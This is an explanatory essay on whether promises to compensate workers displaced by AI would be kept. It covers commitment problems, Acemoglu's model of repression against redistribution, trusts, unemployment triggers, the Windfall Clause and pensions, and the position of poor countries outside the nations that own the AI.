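The most successful AI company of 2040 may not exist yet. A stake in OpenAI or Anthropic would be worth little if a newcomer overtook both. Sanders's bill deals with this better than the companies' offers do, because every new company would owe half its shares soon after its AI sales passed $200 million. The bill also has rules against moving abroad to escape the tax, but founders might start their companies in another country.

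An index fund would add new companies automatically, though often after much of their growth. AI companies might also not be the main winners if competition shifted their profits to the firms that use AI or to the owners of land and electricity. OpenAI's proposal to invest in firms that adopt AI would cover the first of these cases.

### Equal payments and unequal needs

An equal payout gives as much to a millionaire as to someone who has just lost a job. In *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age*, former White House economic adviser Gene Sperling argues that both universal basic income and universal basic capital would use up money that could do more good elsewhere. He puts the cost of an earlier plan by Altman to give everyone equity at about $3.6 trillion a year. He says the government could spend roughly $1 trillion a year less than a basic income would cost and still help fund 20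 million caring and teaching jobs at $75,000 each, and also pay for child allowances, wage bonuses, and retraining or wage insurance.

Supporters of equal payments reply that programmes for everyone are harder to cut. Sperling thinks a programme that included much of the middle class would have most of the same political support and cost less. Equal payments also avoid the need to prove whose job AI took. Cannon suggests a compromise in which people qualify if unemployment in their industry rises to one and a half times its ten-year average. That would be quicker than investigating each layoff, but it could miss young people who have never had a job.

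The objection is strongest in the early years of displacement, when most people still have wages and the fund is small. Under full displacement, nearly everyone without much property would need an income, so an equal payment would waste much less. A fund could start by supporting people who had lost their work and include more people as its value grew. But those still waiting would have to trust a later government to include them.

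## Whether promises of compensation would be kept

Any scheme that pays displaced people for decades depends on what later governments and owners decide. Economists call it a commitment problem when nobody believes a promise of later payment because the payer will have no reason to pay when the time comes.

### A promise in two periods

Suppose a group of workers can still stop AI from taking their jobs, by striking or by voting for a ban. Together they earn 6 a year, and automation would bring the owners of AI 10 a year. The owners promise to pay the workers 8 a year permanently if they allow the automation. Both sides would gain from this deal, because the workers would have 8 instead of 6 and the owners would keep 2 instead of nothing.

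A few years later, AI does the work and nobody can easily reverse the change. The displaced workers can still protest or riot, but this would now cost the owners only 3 a year. Owners who care only about money will pay at most 3 a year to avoid that. By cutting the payment from 8 to 3, they keep 7 a year instead of 2.

Workers who foresee this block automation, because their wage of 6 is more than the 3 that the payment will soon fall to. Both sides then miss a deal that would have left each of them 2 a year better off. The owners could easily have afforded the payment of 8 in that deal, but nothing would have made them keep paying it.

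Testing a real promise this way means estimating what the payer would lose by breaking it when the payment is due, not when the promise is made. A good payment record from years when the economy needed workers isn't enough to show that the payer will keep the promise.

The example also assumes that AI displaces everyone at once. If it displaces one occupation after another, accountants and nurses may resist harder after seeing owners cheat the translators. That risk gives owners a reason to keep paying the translators, but only while the owners still need another group's cooperation.

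### Why such bargains fail

Daron Acemoglu argued in 2003 that societies often miss deals that would leave everyone better off because the people who control the state cannot bind themselves to keep their promises. Two companies can agree on whatever produces the most and divide the gain because a court will enforce their contract, but no court can reliably do this to the people who control the state. *The Political Coase Theorem* reports a laboratory experiment on this idea, in which players reached better outcomes when they had more ways to bind themselves, even when using those ways meant giving another player more power.

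Acemoglu and Robinson argue in *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* that people who expect to lose power have a stronger reason to resist change than people who expect to lose only income. People who keep power can make sure that their compensation continues, while those who lose it have to trust the winners to keep compensating them.

*Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2002) applies the argument to ruling elites. Rulers are most likely to block development when they face little competition but could still lose power. Secure rulers have little to fear from new industries, and rulers with strong competitors risk being replaced if they hold their country back. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why the landed aristocracies of Russia and Austria-Hungary blocked industrialisation while Britain, Germany and the United States industrialised.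 They also find that a threat from abroad can make rulers less likely to block change.

Workers facing AI could also lose political power, so even a generous offer of compensation might not win them over. But a government that fears falling behind a foreign rival has less patience with anyone who wants to slow AI down.

Foreign Affairs' *The Coming AI Backlash* (2025) describes how promises of compensation tend to lapse. Before a country adopts a technology or signs a trade agreement, the expected winners promise to compensate the losers to gain their support. Afterwards, reversing the change would cost too much, and the winners no longer need that support. Governments then underfund the compensation, run it badly or abandon it. Trade Adjustment Assistance, which lapsed once there was no trade deal to pass, fits this pattern.

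The same article also gives a reason for politicians to keep paying. It cites the political economist Yotam Margalit, who found that during George W. Bush's presidency, the governing party did better in counties where more laid-off workers qualified for retraining. Politicians who need the votes of displaced people may keep a promise that the owners of AI would rather break.

### A model of payment and force

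In an open letter for the 2025 Davos summit, 100 millionaires described the choice facing the rich as "taxes or pitchforks". In *Automation and Repression*, Acemoglu and colleagues add a third option, force, and work out when a government that serves only capital owners would use it.

In the model, the economy consists of many tasks that either a person or a machine can do. Companies automate a task when a machine is cheaper. As the stock of machines grows, machines take over more tasks and labour's share of income falls.

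Workers then decide whether to revolt. A revolt succeeds only if enough of them join, and each knows only roughly how strong the government is. Those who join give up their wages, while the reward for winning rises with the owners' income per worker. The government's chance of survival therefore depends on the ratio of workers' income to owners' income. If workers' income falls from one and a half times owners' income to half of it, the chance of survival falls by two thirds.

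Individual companies ignore this danger because one company's machines hardly affect it. A government acting for all owners would take it into account. If it could neither compensate workers nor repress them, it would limit automation to the level at which total wages are highest.

Redistribution lets the government allow more automation. The government taxes all income and spends the money on public services, which workers would lose if they revolted. As labour's share of income falls, workers have less to lose from a revolt and more to gain, so the government has to tax more. Repression costs a fixed share of output however much companies automate, and it makes a successful revolt unlikely.

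The table applies the model's formulas to the values in one of the paper's illustrations, where repression costs 65 percent of output and leaves a 5 percent chance of a successful revolt.

| | Labour share of 20% | Labour share near zero |
|---|---|---|
| Tax rate under redistribution | 47% | 50% |
| Government's chance of survival under redistribution | 77% | 62% |
| Owners' expected income under redistribution | 32% of output | 31% of output |
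| Owners' expected income under repression | 14% of output | 33% of output |

When the labour share is 20 percent, owners receive 80 percent of output. Repression would leave them 15 percent, with a 95 percent chance of keeping it, so redistribution is much better for them. When the labour share is close to zero, owners receive nearly everything. Redistribution would leave them half, with a 38 percent chance of losing it all. Repression would leave them only 35 percent, but it is much safer, so it is slightly better for them.

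The government in the model would pay workers at first and later repress them. It can't commit to keep paying, because it chooses again at every moment. If the threat of revolt were stronger, it would repress them from the beginning. Acemoglu and colleagues also let companies in the model create new tasks for people, but this doesn't change how strong the threat has to be before the government prefers repression.

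The model can also start with a democracy, in which workers vote for the highest tax the government can collect. Owners can then mount a coup and repress the workers. If repression cost 10 percent of output and left a 5 percent chance of revolt, owners could expect to keep 85.5 percent of output after a coup. In the long run, they would therefore prefer a coup to any tax above 14.5 percent of output. Yet American taxes already raise about 25 percent of output, and many European countries collect far more, without coups. The model evidently omits something that protects democracies, possibly something that automation would weaken, such as the need for workers and soldiers.

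### The assumptions behind the result

The result depends heavily on what repression costs. In the long run, redistribution takes half of the owners' income and still leaves them at risk, so in the formulas repression is better for them unless it costs roughly half of output or more. Countries now spend about 2.5 percent of world output on their armed forces. Repression would cost more than that, since it also drives away investors and skilled people, but probably far less than half. Acemoglu and colleagues add that AI surveillance could make repression cheaper.

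But the model also excludes the mildest threats, which redistribution alone could remove. If a 10 percent tax were enough to make revolt unattractive, owners would rather pay it than spend 15 percent of output on repression. So owners would choose redistribution if people were fairly easy to satisfy or force were very expensive.

The paper also assumes that the government cares only about owners. Real governments also answer to voters, judges and officials, and some owners would dislike living in a police state. The paper doesn't test its theory statistically, and its conclusion calls for systematic evidence on how automation affects politics. It gives a good reason not to expect payments to continue by themselves, but it can't show how likely repression is.

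### Whether abundance makes promises easier to keep

Owners in a very rich society would still gain by breaking such promises, even though keeping them would be cheap. In the two-period example, suppose total output grows from 100 to 1,000 while the promised payment stays at 8 and the displaced can still cost the owners only 3. Breaking the promise saves the owners 5 a year, as before, but this is now 0.5 percent of output instead of 5 percent. Growth gives the owners no new reason to pay, but a weaker reason, such as sympathy, habit or the wish to avoid a scandal, is now enough.

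This reply works if people want only their old standard of living. If AI displaced all workers, matching today's labour income would take 23 percent of output after ten years of growth at 10 percent a year, but only 3 percent after thirty. For about the first 26 years, repression that cost 5 percent of output would be cheaper than paying people, and after that it would be more expensive. Governments would be most tempted to break the promise in the early years, though displaced people would probably also have the most leverage then.

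The payment doesn't shrink as a share of output if people compare themselves with the owners. Acemoglu and colleagues build in this comparison by assuming that the reward for revolt rises with the owners' income. In the extreme case, people would demand the 60 percent of output that labour used to receive, and the owners would save that whole share by breaking a promise to pay it, however rich they became.

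People's real demands probably lie in between, since voters have expected better public services as their countries grew richer. But higher expectations raise the payment only if people can act on them. A group that wants 60 percent of output but can cost the owners only 3 percent of it will probably get no more than 3 percent, unless the owners are generous.

### Goodwill, habit and the need for customers

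Once displaced people have lost their leverage, their compensation depends heavily on others' generosity. Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, a series of essays on AI policy, points out that a government could then stop paying a basic income. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a world in which elites no longer depend on workers and so have no incentive to support a basic income, and in which shared national identity and empathy between classes also break down. Carvalho presents this scenario as unlikely but catastrophic.

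Owners taxed to fund compensation would get back only part of the money as profit, so their need for customers is a weaker reason to support payments than some people expect. Suppose the government taxes an owner $100 and gives it to a displaced person, who spends it on the owner's products. If those products cost $60 to make, the owner makes a $40 profit and is still $60 worse off. The reason is stronger for sellers of things that cost almost nothing to copy, such as software, and weakest for sellers of housing and food. In another of the *AI & Jobs* essays, Leicht notes that total consumption would be about the same without the payments, because the owners could spend the money themselves.

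Leicht still expects institutions to work fairly well for some time after full automation. Laws and habits change slowly, and most people don't look for every chance to save money at others' expense. But today's welfare states also rest on shared experience, because people who have worked and could imagine losing their jobs see benefits as insurance. A small class of owners who had never feared unemployment might see the same benefits as a gift to strangers. Support would then erode slowly, and by the time displaced people noticed, they would have no leverage to restore it.

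If the economy grew fast, very little goodwill might be enough to support displaced people. Americans give about 2 percent of national output to charity. After roughly 22 years of 10 percent growth, that share would pay for an income floor of $15,000 a year for every American. However, most donations now go to causes other than poverty relief, and donors choose whom to help.

Leicht doubts that low cost does much to protect a program from being cut, and cites the American cuts to foreign aid. Aid was only about 1 percent of federal spending and did a lot of good, but the government cut it anyway. The recipients couldn't vote in American elections, so their case shows what can happen to people who depend on goodwill alone. Displaced citizens would be in a similar position only if their votes had also stopped mattering.

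### Paying in advance

Workers who are compensated in advance don't depend on a later decision to pay. In the two-period example, displaced workers end up with 3 a year instead of their old wage of 6. Over 20 years the shortfall is 60, ignoring interest, so the owners could win the workers' agreement by paying them 60 at the start. That is six years of the gains from automation, and the owners would have to pay it before earning those gains.

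A later government can also take compensation money back by taxing wealth, or reduce its value by letting prices rise, as happened with the samurai's bonds. People who have already spent the money have nothing left to bargain with.

### Shares in people's own names

Property law protects shares, but governments have seized individual savings. In 2008, Argentina took over nearly $30 billion that workers held in private pension accounts and promised them state pensions instead. Two years later, Hungary told about 3 million people that they would stop earning a state pension if they kept their private pension funds, and nearly all of them gave up the funds.

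Both governments could take pension accounts without confiscating shares in general, because the accounts were a separate legal category. A special "AI dividend account" would be just as easy to single out. Ordinary shares would be safer, because rich investors own them too.

### Constitutional rules

The Illinois constitution bars the state from reducing public employees' pensions, and in 2015 the state's Supreme Court struck down cuts on that ground, even though Illinois was badly short of money. Alaska's dividend had no such protection, because its formula was set by ordinary law.

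Michigan's constitution has a rule much like the one in Illinois, but it didn't protect Detroit's pensioners. After the city went bankrupt in 2013, a federal judge ruled that bankruptcy law allowed it to cut pensions. Most retired city employees lost 4.5 percent of their monthly pension and all future cost-of-living increases.

A promise of compensation written into the US Constitution would be hard to repeal. Amendments normally need the support of two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states, so a displaced majority that still had the vote could block a change for a long time. The promise would protect people much less if the government ignored the courts or filled them with judges who read it narrowly. The amendment requirements would also make the promise hard to adopt.

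### Independent trusts

A trust takes assets out of the government's budget and gives trustees a legal duty to manage them for the beneficiaries. This makes the money harder to divert quietly, provided the trustees are independent and someone checks their work.

The US government has long acted as trustee for Native Americans who own land individually, collecting rent and royalties from companies that drill, log or graze cattle there. In 1996 Elouise Cobell, a member of the Blackfeet Nation, sued because the government couldn't account for the money. The case settled 13 years later for $3.4 billion. The landowners had relied on the government's records, so they couldn't prove how much it owed them.

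A trust for displaced people could reduce this risk by publishing its accounts and letting the beneficiaries elect some of the trustees. Spreading the assets across several trusts would also limit the damage one group of trustees could do. A legislature could still tax the trusts or change the law that governs them.

### Triggers tied to unemployment

A trigger starts payments automatically when some measure crosses a set level. In *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, Andrew Hall suggests that AI companies could make commitments to share profits and compensate workers that take effect only if unemployment reaches a certain level. He draws on economists' idea that institutions built in calm periods can restrain politics in turbulent ones.

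A promise to compensate people if AI destroys many jobs is easier to obtain now, because a company or politician who doubts that this will happen doesn't expect to pay. If a law already requires payments to start once job losses reach a set level, opponents have to pass another law to stop the payments. In the United States, that usually requires the agreement of both houses of Congress and the president.

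A trigger designed for recessions could end compensation while people are still displaced, because it may require unemployment to be rising as well as high. One American programme automatically extends unemployment benefits during bad times. Under one of its rules, a state's unemployment rate must be at least 6.5 percent and at least 1.1 times the rate in one of the previous two years. If unemployment rose from 4 to 10 percent and stayed there, the extra benefits would stop after about two years, because 10 percent would no longer count as an increase. In 2010, Congress let states look back three years to keep this from happening after the financial crisis.

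Hall wants better measurement before anyone relies on triggers. AI companies hold some of the most useful data on how people use their systems, but a company that had to pay when job losses rose would have a reason to underreport them. Official employment surveys are less detailed but harder for a company to manipulate.

### The Windfall Clause and other company promises

In 2020, researchers led by Cullen O'Keefe proposed the Windfall Clause, a contract in which an AI company promises to give away part of its profits if they ever become extraordinarily large. The share rises with the company's profits relative to world output. Suppose, for example, that a company promises half of any yearly profit above 1 percent of world output, or about $1.2 trillion. It would owe nothing today, but if it earned $3.2 trillion in a year, it would owe $1 trillion, about $120 for each person in the world.

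Companies might sign early because each thinks it will probably never have to pay, while the good publicity starts at once. A court could enforce the contract against an ordinary company. But a company with profits large enough to trigger payment would be unusually powerful, and it could save trillions of dollars by escaping the contract. It could move profits to a related company that hadn't signed, or reinvest so much that it reported little profit. The largest profits could also go to a competitor that never signed.

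OpenAI's history shows how such a promise can change before it comes due. When OpenAI set up a for-profit company in 2019, it limited the first investors' returns to 100 times their investment. Everything beyond that would go to the non-profit that controlled the company. OpenAI removed the limit when it restructured in October 2025, and the non-profit received about a quarter of the shares instead. Those shares were worth far more at the time than a claim on profits that might never exist. But if OpenAI earned the enormous profits that the limit was meant for, the non-profit would get much less than under the original terms. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the change and won some conditions, so outsiders had some power over it.

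Many company promises are weaker than this. The New Republic quotes Tamay Besiroglu, a founder of Mechanize, as saying that AI would create "radical abundance" that could fund a basic income for people who lose their jobs. His prediction about what other people might do with the money obliges nobody to pay. Anthropic has announced a fund, but its board can decide not to add money to it.

Hall doubts that AI companies can design a settlement in advance, and compares their proposals to an offer in a negotiation that hasn't begun. Displaced people have not yet organised, so nobody can accept the offer for them or make the companies honour it. Hall also expects that once job losses are severe, the public will demand much more, including bans on AI in some industries, a right for workers to refuse automation, and far higher taxes. A shorter working week or a modest public fund would then look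 like an attempt to avoid larger concessions.

This argument is persuasive about promises of future policy, but less so about property that changes hands now. If a company irrevocably gave shares to millions of people, they would own those shares whether or not anyone had negotiated for them, and they could still ask for more later.

Companies would have a stronger reason to keep paying if local permission for data centres expired, say, every ten years and voters renewed it only if the payments had continued. In the two-period example, a company's loss from breaking the promise would then stay near 10 instead of falling to 3. The threat of non-renewal would be weaker if the region came to depend so heavily on the company's AI systems that closing a data centre would hurt residents more than losing the payments.

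## People outside the countries that own the AI

Almost every protection considered so far is something a government owes its own citizens. A Kenyan who loses a job to AI can't vote in American elections, draw Social Security or collect a dividend from a US public fund. The argument that displaced people now have votes, welfare states and property therefore depends on how many of the world's people have them in a place where they would help.

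### Where the AI income is likely to arise

The United States has about 4 percent of the world's people and most of its AI hardware. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up there, and about 10 percent in China. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The location of the chips affects who can tax the buildings or cut off their electricity, but ownership is a better guide to where the profits will go.

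Counting models makes AI income look far more evenly spread than it is. American companies produced 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese companies 30, according to The Next Web (2026). Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI and only $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, though these figures leave out state funding, which matters more in China. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together. And even in China, 1.4 billion people can't vote out their government.

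### How many people have a benefit to fall back on

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, tracks who has any social protection. The table gives figures from the ILO's *World Social Protection Report 2024–26*, with coverage as of 2023.

| Countries | People with at least one benefit | Unemployed people who receive cash benefits | Spending, excluding health care, as a share of output |
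|---|---|---|---|
| High-income | 85.9% | 56.1% | 16.2% |
| Upper-middle-income | 71.2% | 17.0% | 8.5% |
| Lower-middle-income | 32.4% | 2.5% | 4.2% |
| Low-income | 9.7% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Worldwide, 52.4 percent of people are covered by at least one social protection benefit, and 3.8 billion are covered by none. At the present rate of progress, everyone would have at least one by 2073.

Even the 52.4 percent figure uses a loose definition of coverage. It includes anyone who receives at least one cash benefit or pays into at least one scheme (Our World in Data, *Share covered by at least one social protection benefit*, 2026). A factory worker who contributes to a pension fund counts as covered, even if they would receive nothing for 30 years after losing their job. Unemployment coverage is the more relevant measure for displacement, and it is 16.7 percent worldwide.

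Much of the existing social protection coverage also depends on wages. According to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026), 35.1 percent of the world's people are covered through schemes that require contributions, and only 17.3 percent through schemes that don't. If AI took the jobs of people in contributory schemes, many would stop contributing just when they needed help.

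### The worldwide bill

Paying each of the world's 8.2 billion people $10,000 a year would cost $82 trillion, roughly 70 percent of the world's present output of about $120 trillion. If output were ten times larger, the same payment would take about 7 percent of it.

Those percentages are calculated as if the world were one country with one treasury. In 2025, rich governments gave $174.3 billion in foreign aid, or 0.26 percent of their combined national income, according to the OECD (2026). The $82 trillion is 470 times as much. Aid was 0.34 percent of donors' income in 2024, and the 23.1 percent drop after inflation was the largest on record. The United States cut its aid by more than half. The OECD expects aid to fall another 5.8 percent in 2026. Only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden exceeded the UN's target of 0.7 percent.

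Donor countries spend some of this money at home on housing refugees. Where the rest goes depends on more than poverty. Including money from EU institutions, Ukraine received $44.9 billion, more than donor governments gave directly to all of sub-Saharan Africa.

A more realistic assumption is that donors would become ten times richer but give the same share of their income. They now give 0.26 percent of a combined income of about $67 trillion. The same share of ten times that income would be $1.7 trillion, or about $250 a year for each of the roughly 7 billion people who live elsewhere. At Norway's rate of 1.03 percent, each person would get about $1,000. Paying each of them the full $10,000 would take about 10 percent of donors' larger income, 40 times the share they give now.

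Lower standards bring the cost down a long way.

| Standard | Cost per year | Share of world output now | Share if output were ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 for everyone | $82 trillion | 68% | 7% |
| $3 a day for everyone | $9 trillion | 7.5% | 0.7% |
| The ILO's basic floor in poorer countries | $1.4 trillion | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| $3 a day for the 826 million people who now live on less | $0.9 trillion | 0.8% | 0.1% |

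The $3 line, which the UN uses for extreme poverty, accounts for lower prices in poor countries, so the costs in those two rows would be lower at market exchange rates.

The ILO's floor consists of essential health care and five cash benefits, and the $1.4 trillion is what low- and middle-income countries would have to add to their current spending. The poorest countries can't fund this alone, since their share equals 52.3 percent of their output. But if donors were ten times as rich as they are now, they could cover the whole $1.4 trillion with less than the 0.26 percent of their income they give today. This is the strongest reason for optimism in these figures, but it would be harder in practice, because present aid already has other uses and the ILO's estimate is for an economy in which most adults still work.

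### Losing the market for cheap labour

The countries that escaped poverty fastest in the past half-century, mostly in East Asia, began by selling goods made with cheap labour. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, describe how factories brought in wages, foreign currency and tax revenue, and how what people learned there let them move on to more complex products. Advisers once told South Korea that its comparative advantage was growing rice, but it industrialised instead. If machines can sew shirts and assemble phones for less than the lowest wage, poor countries can no longer attract factories by offering low wages.

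Korinek and Stiglitz use a small model to show that a poor country could become poorer outright while the world grew richer. The poor country has only labour to sell. In the world economy, k is the amount of capital per worker and α is the share of income that goes to capital, which gives:

**wage = (1 − α) × k^α**

Suppose k is 2, in the model's units, and a new technology raises α from 0.4 to 0.5. Output per worker, k^α, rises 7 percent, from 1.32 to 1.41. The wage falls from 0.79 to 0.71, so the poor country loses 11 percent of its income. If k were 10, the same technology would raise the wage by 5 percent, because the extra output would outweigh labour's smaller share.

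If the winners and losers from AI lived in the same country, its government could tax the winners to compensate the losers and leave everyone better off. No institution can do that between countries, and Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that governments would be willing to do it even if one existed. A crowded country that exports textiles to pay for imported food would be in the most danger, since its wages could fall below the cost of food.

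Wages may recover as investors build up capital, but Korinek and Stiglitz, like Barnett, find that scarce land or natural resources can prevent this. The gains could then go to countries with copper or good farmland, unless AI also reduced the world's need for these resources.

*Simulating Endogenous Global Automation* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2021) models how automation in some regions can harm others by drawing investment away from them. Companies automate where labour is expensive, which raises the return on capital there, so investors move money out of regions where workers are still cheaper than machines. In the simulations, if automation continues recent trends, output in 2050 is 12.9 percent higher in Western Europe and 5.1 percent higher in the United States than it would be without that automation. India, Brazil and sub-Saharan Africa end up worse off, as do 85.7 percent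 of the world's low-skilled workers.

In the simulation, forcing companies to automate raises output in only one of the poorer regions, India. The gain there is at most 1.5 percent, and low- and middle-skilled Indians are worse off. A basic income costing 4 to 5 percent of American output ensures that no generation of Americans loses, but only Americans receive it.

*The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye, 2026) uses a newer version of the model, which runs to 2100. Sub-Saharan Africa's output per person falls from 5.9 percent of the American level in 2017 to 4.6 percent in 2100 on present trends, and to 1.6 percent if AI raises capital's share of income ten times as fast. Africans would not necessarily become poorer. If American output per person rose fivefold, 1.6 percent of the new level would be about a third more than sub-Saharan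 Africa's output per person in 2017.

The same paper cites a model in which rapid automation makes the US economy 71 percent larger in 2050 but leaves world output almost unchanged, because the investment comes from other countries. If AI mostly moved production between countries, there would be no tenfold larger world economy to pay for a worldwide floor. However, the model treats AI as a change in how much capital production uses, while most forecasts of explosive growth also depend on AI speeding up invention.

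The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) gives a more hopeful estimate, with generative AI putting 4.5 percent of jobs at risk in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2 percent in high-income ones. But AI used in one country can also eliminate jobs in another. An automated factory in Ohio may threaten a garment worker in Bangladesh far more than a chatbot does.

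Poor countries also sell labour through migrants who work abroad. These migrants send home well over $600 billion a year, more than three times all foreign aid. That income would shrink if rich countries stopped needing foreign workers.

### Claims and gifts

People have a claim to something if they can insist on it, either in court or by withholding something the other side wants. Most of the hopeful arguments about poor countries instead describe gifts, which the giver can stop, or benefits that last only while the market provides them.

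Cheap AI services are the most immediate benefit. The World Bank thinks they could let developing countries achieve in a decade what might otherwise take a century, by helping doctors diagnose patients and farmers choose crops. Small, inexpensive tools can do this, though the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) says countries also need to adapt them to local languages and institutions. The tools also need power, and nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity. Even where these services work, they would not replace lost wages.

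Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give people in other countries something closer to a claim on AI. A company can cut off customers who reach its AI over the internet, but it can't easily take back a copy that a hospital in Nairobi has already downloaded. It can stop publishing new versions, though, and the hospital's copy would then become outdated. Someone also has to buy the chips needed to run a large model.

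Falling prices help as long as suppliers compete. In *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary*, Dhanani (2026) describes how poorer countries are gaining a choice of suppliers as China, India and the Gulf states expand what they offer. A government that can turn to a rival supplier has some bargaining power. But when goods get cheaper, a country that used to export them gains as a buyer and loses export income, and people with no income still can't buy them.

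A country that hosted data centres would have computing it could withhold. Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, calibrates a trade model for 85 countries and finds that few could turn cheap electricity into exports of computing. Hardware makes up most of the cost and has a world price, so total costs differ by only 12 to 20 percent between countries. Small worries about regulation, finance or trust are enough to cancel the advantage of cheap electricity. Taiwan is in a much stronger position because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Taiwan's advantage may fade, since TSMC has begun production in the United States.

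A government could also buy shares in AI companies, as Norway's sovereign wealth fund does. Grigorian (2026), in *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, points out that public debt is already high across much of the developing world, so few governments there could afford many shares. Foreign owners also depend on the state where their shares are held, because it can block their access to them. After the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, the United States froze about $7 billion that Afghanistan's central bank kept in New York.

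Proposals for international sharing try to give countries that don't own the AI a right to some of the money it makes, rather than leave them to rely on gifts. Korinek and Stiglitz want global tax rules that let each country tax digital transactions within its borders, along with a minimum tax on capital, stronger competition policy and patent rules that suit poorer countries. A country can enforce a tax on AI sales because companies have to pay it to reach customers there, but the tax raises little where customers are poor. If a low-income country collected 3.7 percent of its output this way, as in Wossnig's simulation of a country like Britain, it would get less than $40 per person.

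The Windfall Clause would reach people regardless of their country's tax base, but they would not be parties to the contract and might have to rely on others to enforce it. A treaty could give them firmer rights, though only against countries that joined. In 1982 a UN convention declared the minerals of the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind and set up an authority to share the proceeds. The United States never ratified the convention, and in 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under American law instead.

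### Indian spinners and weavers

Indian textile workers in the 19th century are the closest precedent, because the machines that displaced them belonged to another country, Britain, which also ruled India. India had been the world's leading exporter of cotton cloth. In the 1810s, Britain charged duties of more than 60 percent on some Indian cottons, while the duty on British cottons entering India was about 2.5 percent. By the 1880s, more than half of the cloth Indians bought was probably imported.

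India's hand spinners, most of them women, lost nearly all their work. The ruin of Dacca's weavers was notorious enough for Bowring to mention it in Parliament, but other weavers survived by using cheap machine-made yarn, and millions of Indians still wove by hand in 1900. Historians therefore disagree about the total loss. An estimate based on Dacca alone would be too high, and one based on the number of surviving looms would leave out the spinners.

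Britain's handloom weavers got little beyond parliamentary inquiries and parish relief. India had no comparable system of relief and no seats in Parliament, where members from Lancashire's mill towns worked against Indian producers. When the colonial government put a 3.5 percent duty on imported cotton cloth in 1896 to raise revenue, it taxed cloth from Indian mills at the same rate so that British exporters would not be at a disadvantage. Displaced voters in rich countries today could similarly demand that AI income go to them first.

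India's textile industry recovered through its own mills, which bought British machines and hired cheap Indian labour. India also gained more control over its tariffs after the First World War, and by the late 1930s its producers had won back most of the home market. Most poor countries now govern themselves, so they can tax imports or AI services from the start. But they would not have India's advantage of cheap labour if AI cost less than their lowest-paid workers for the same work.
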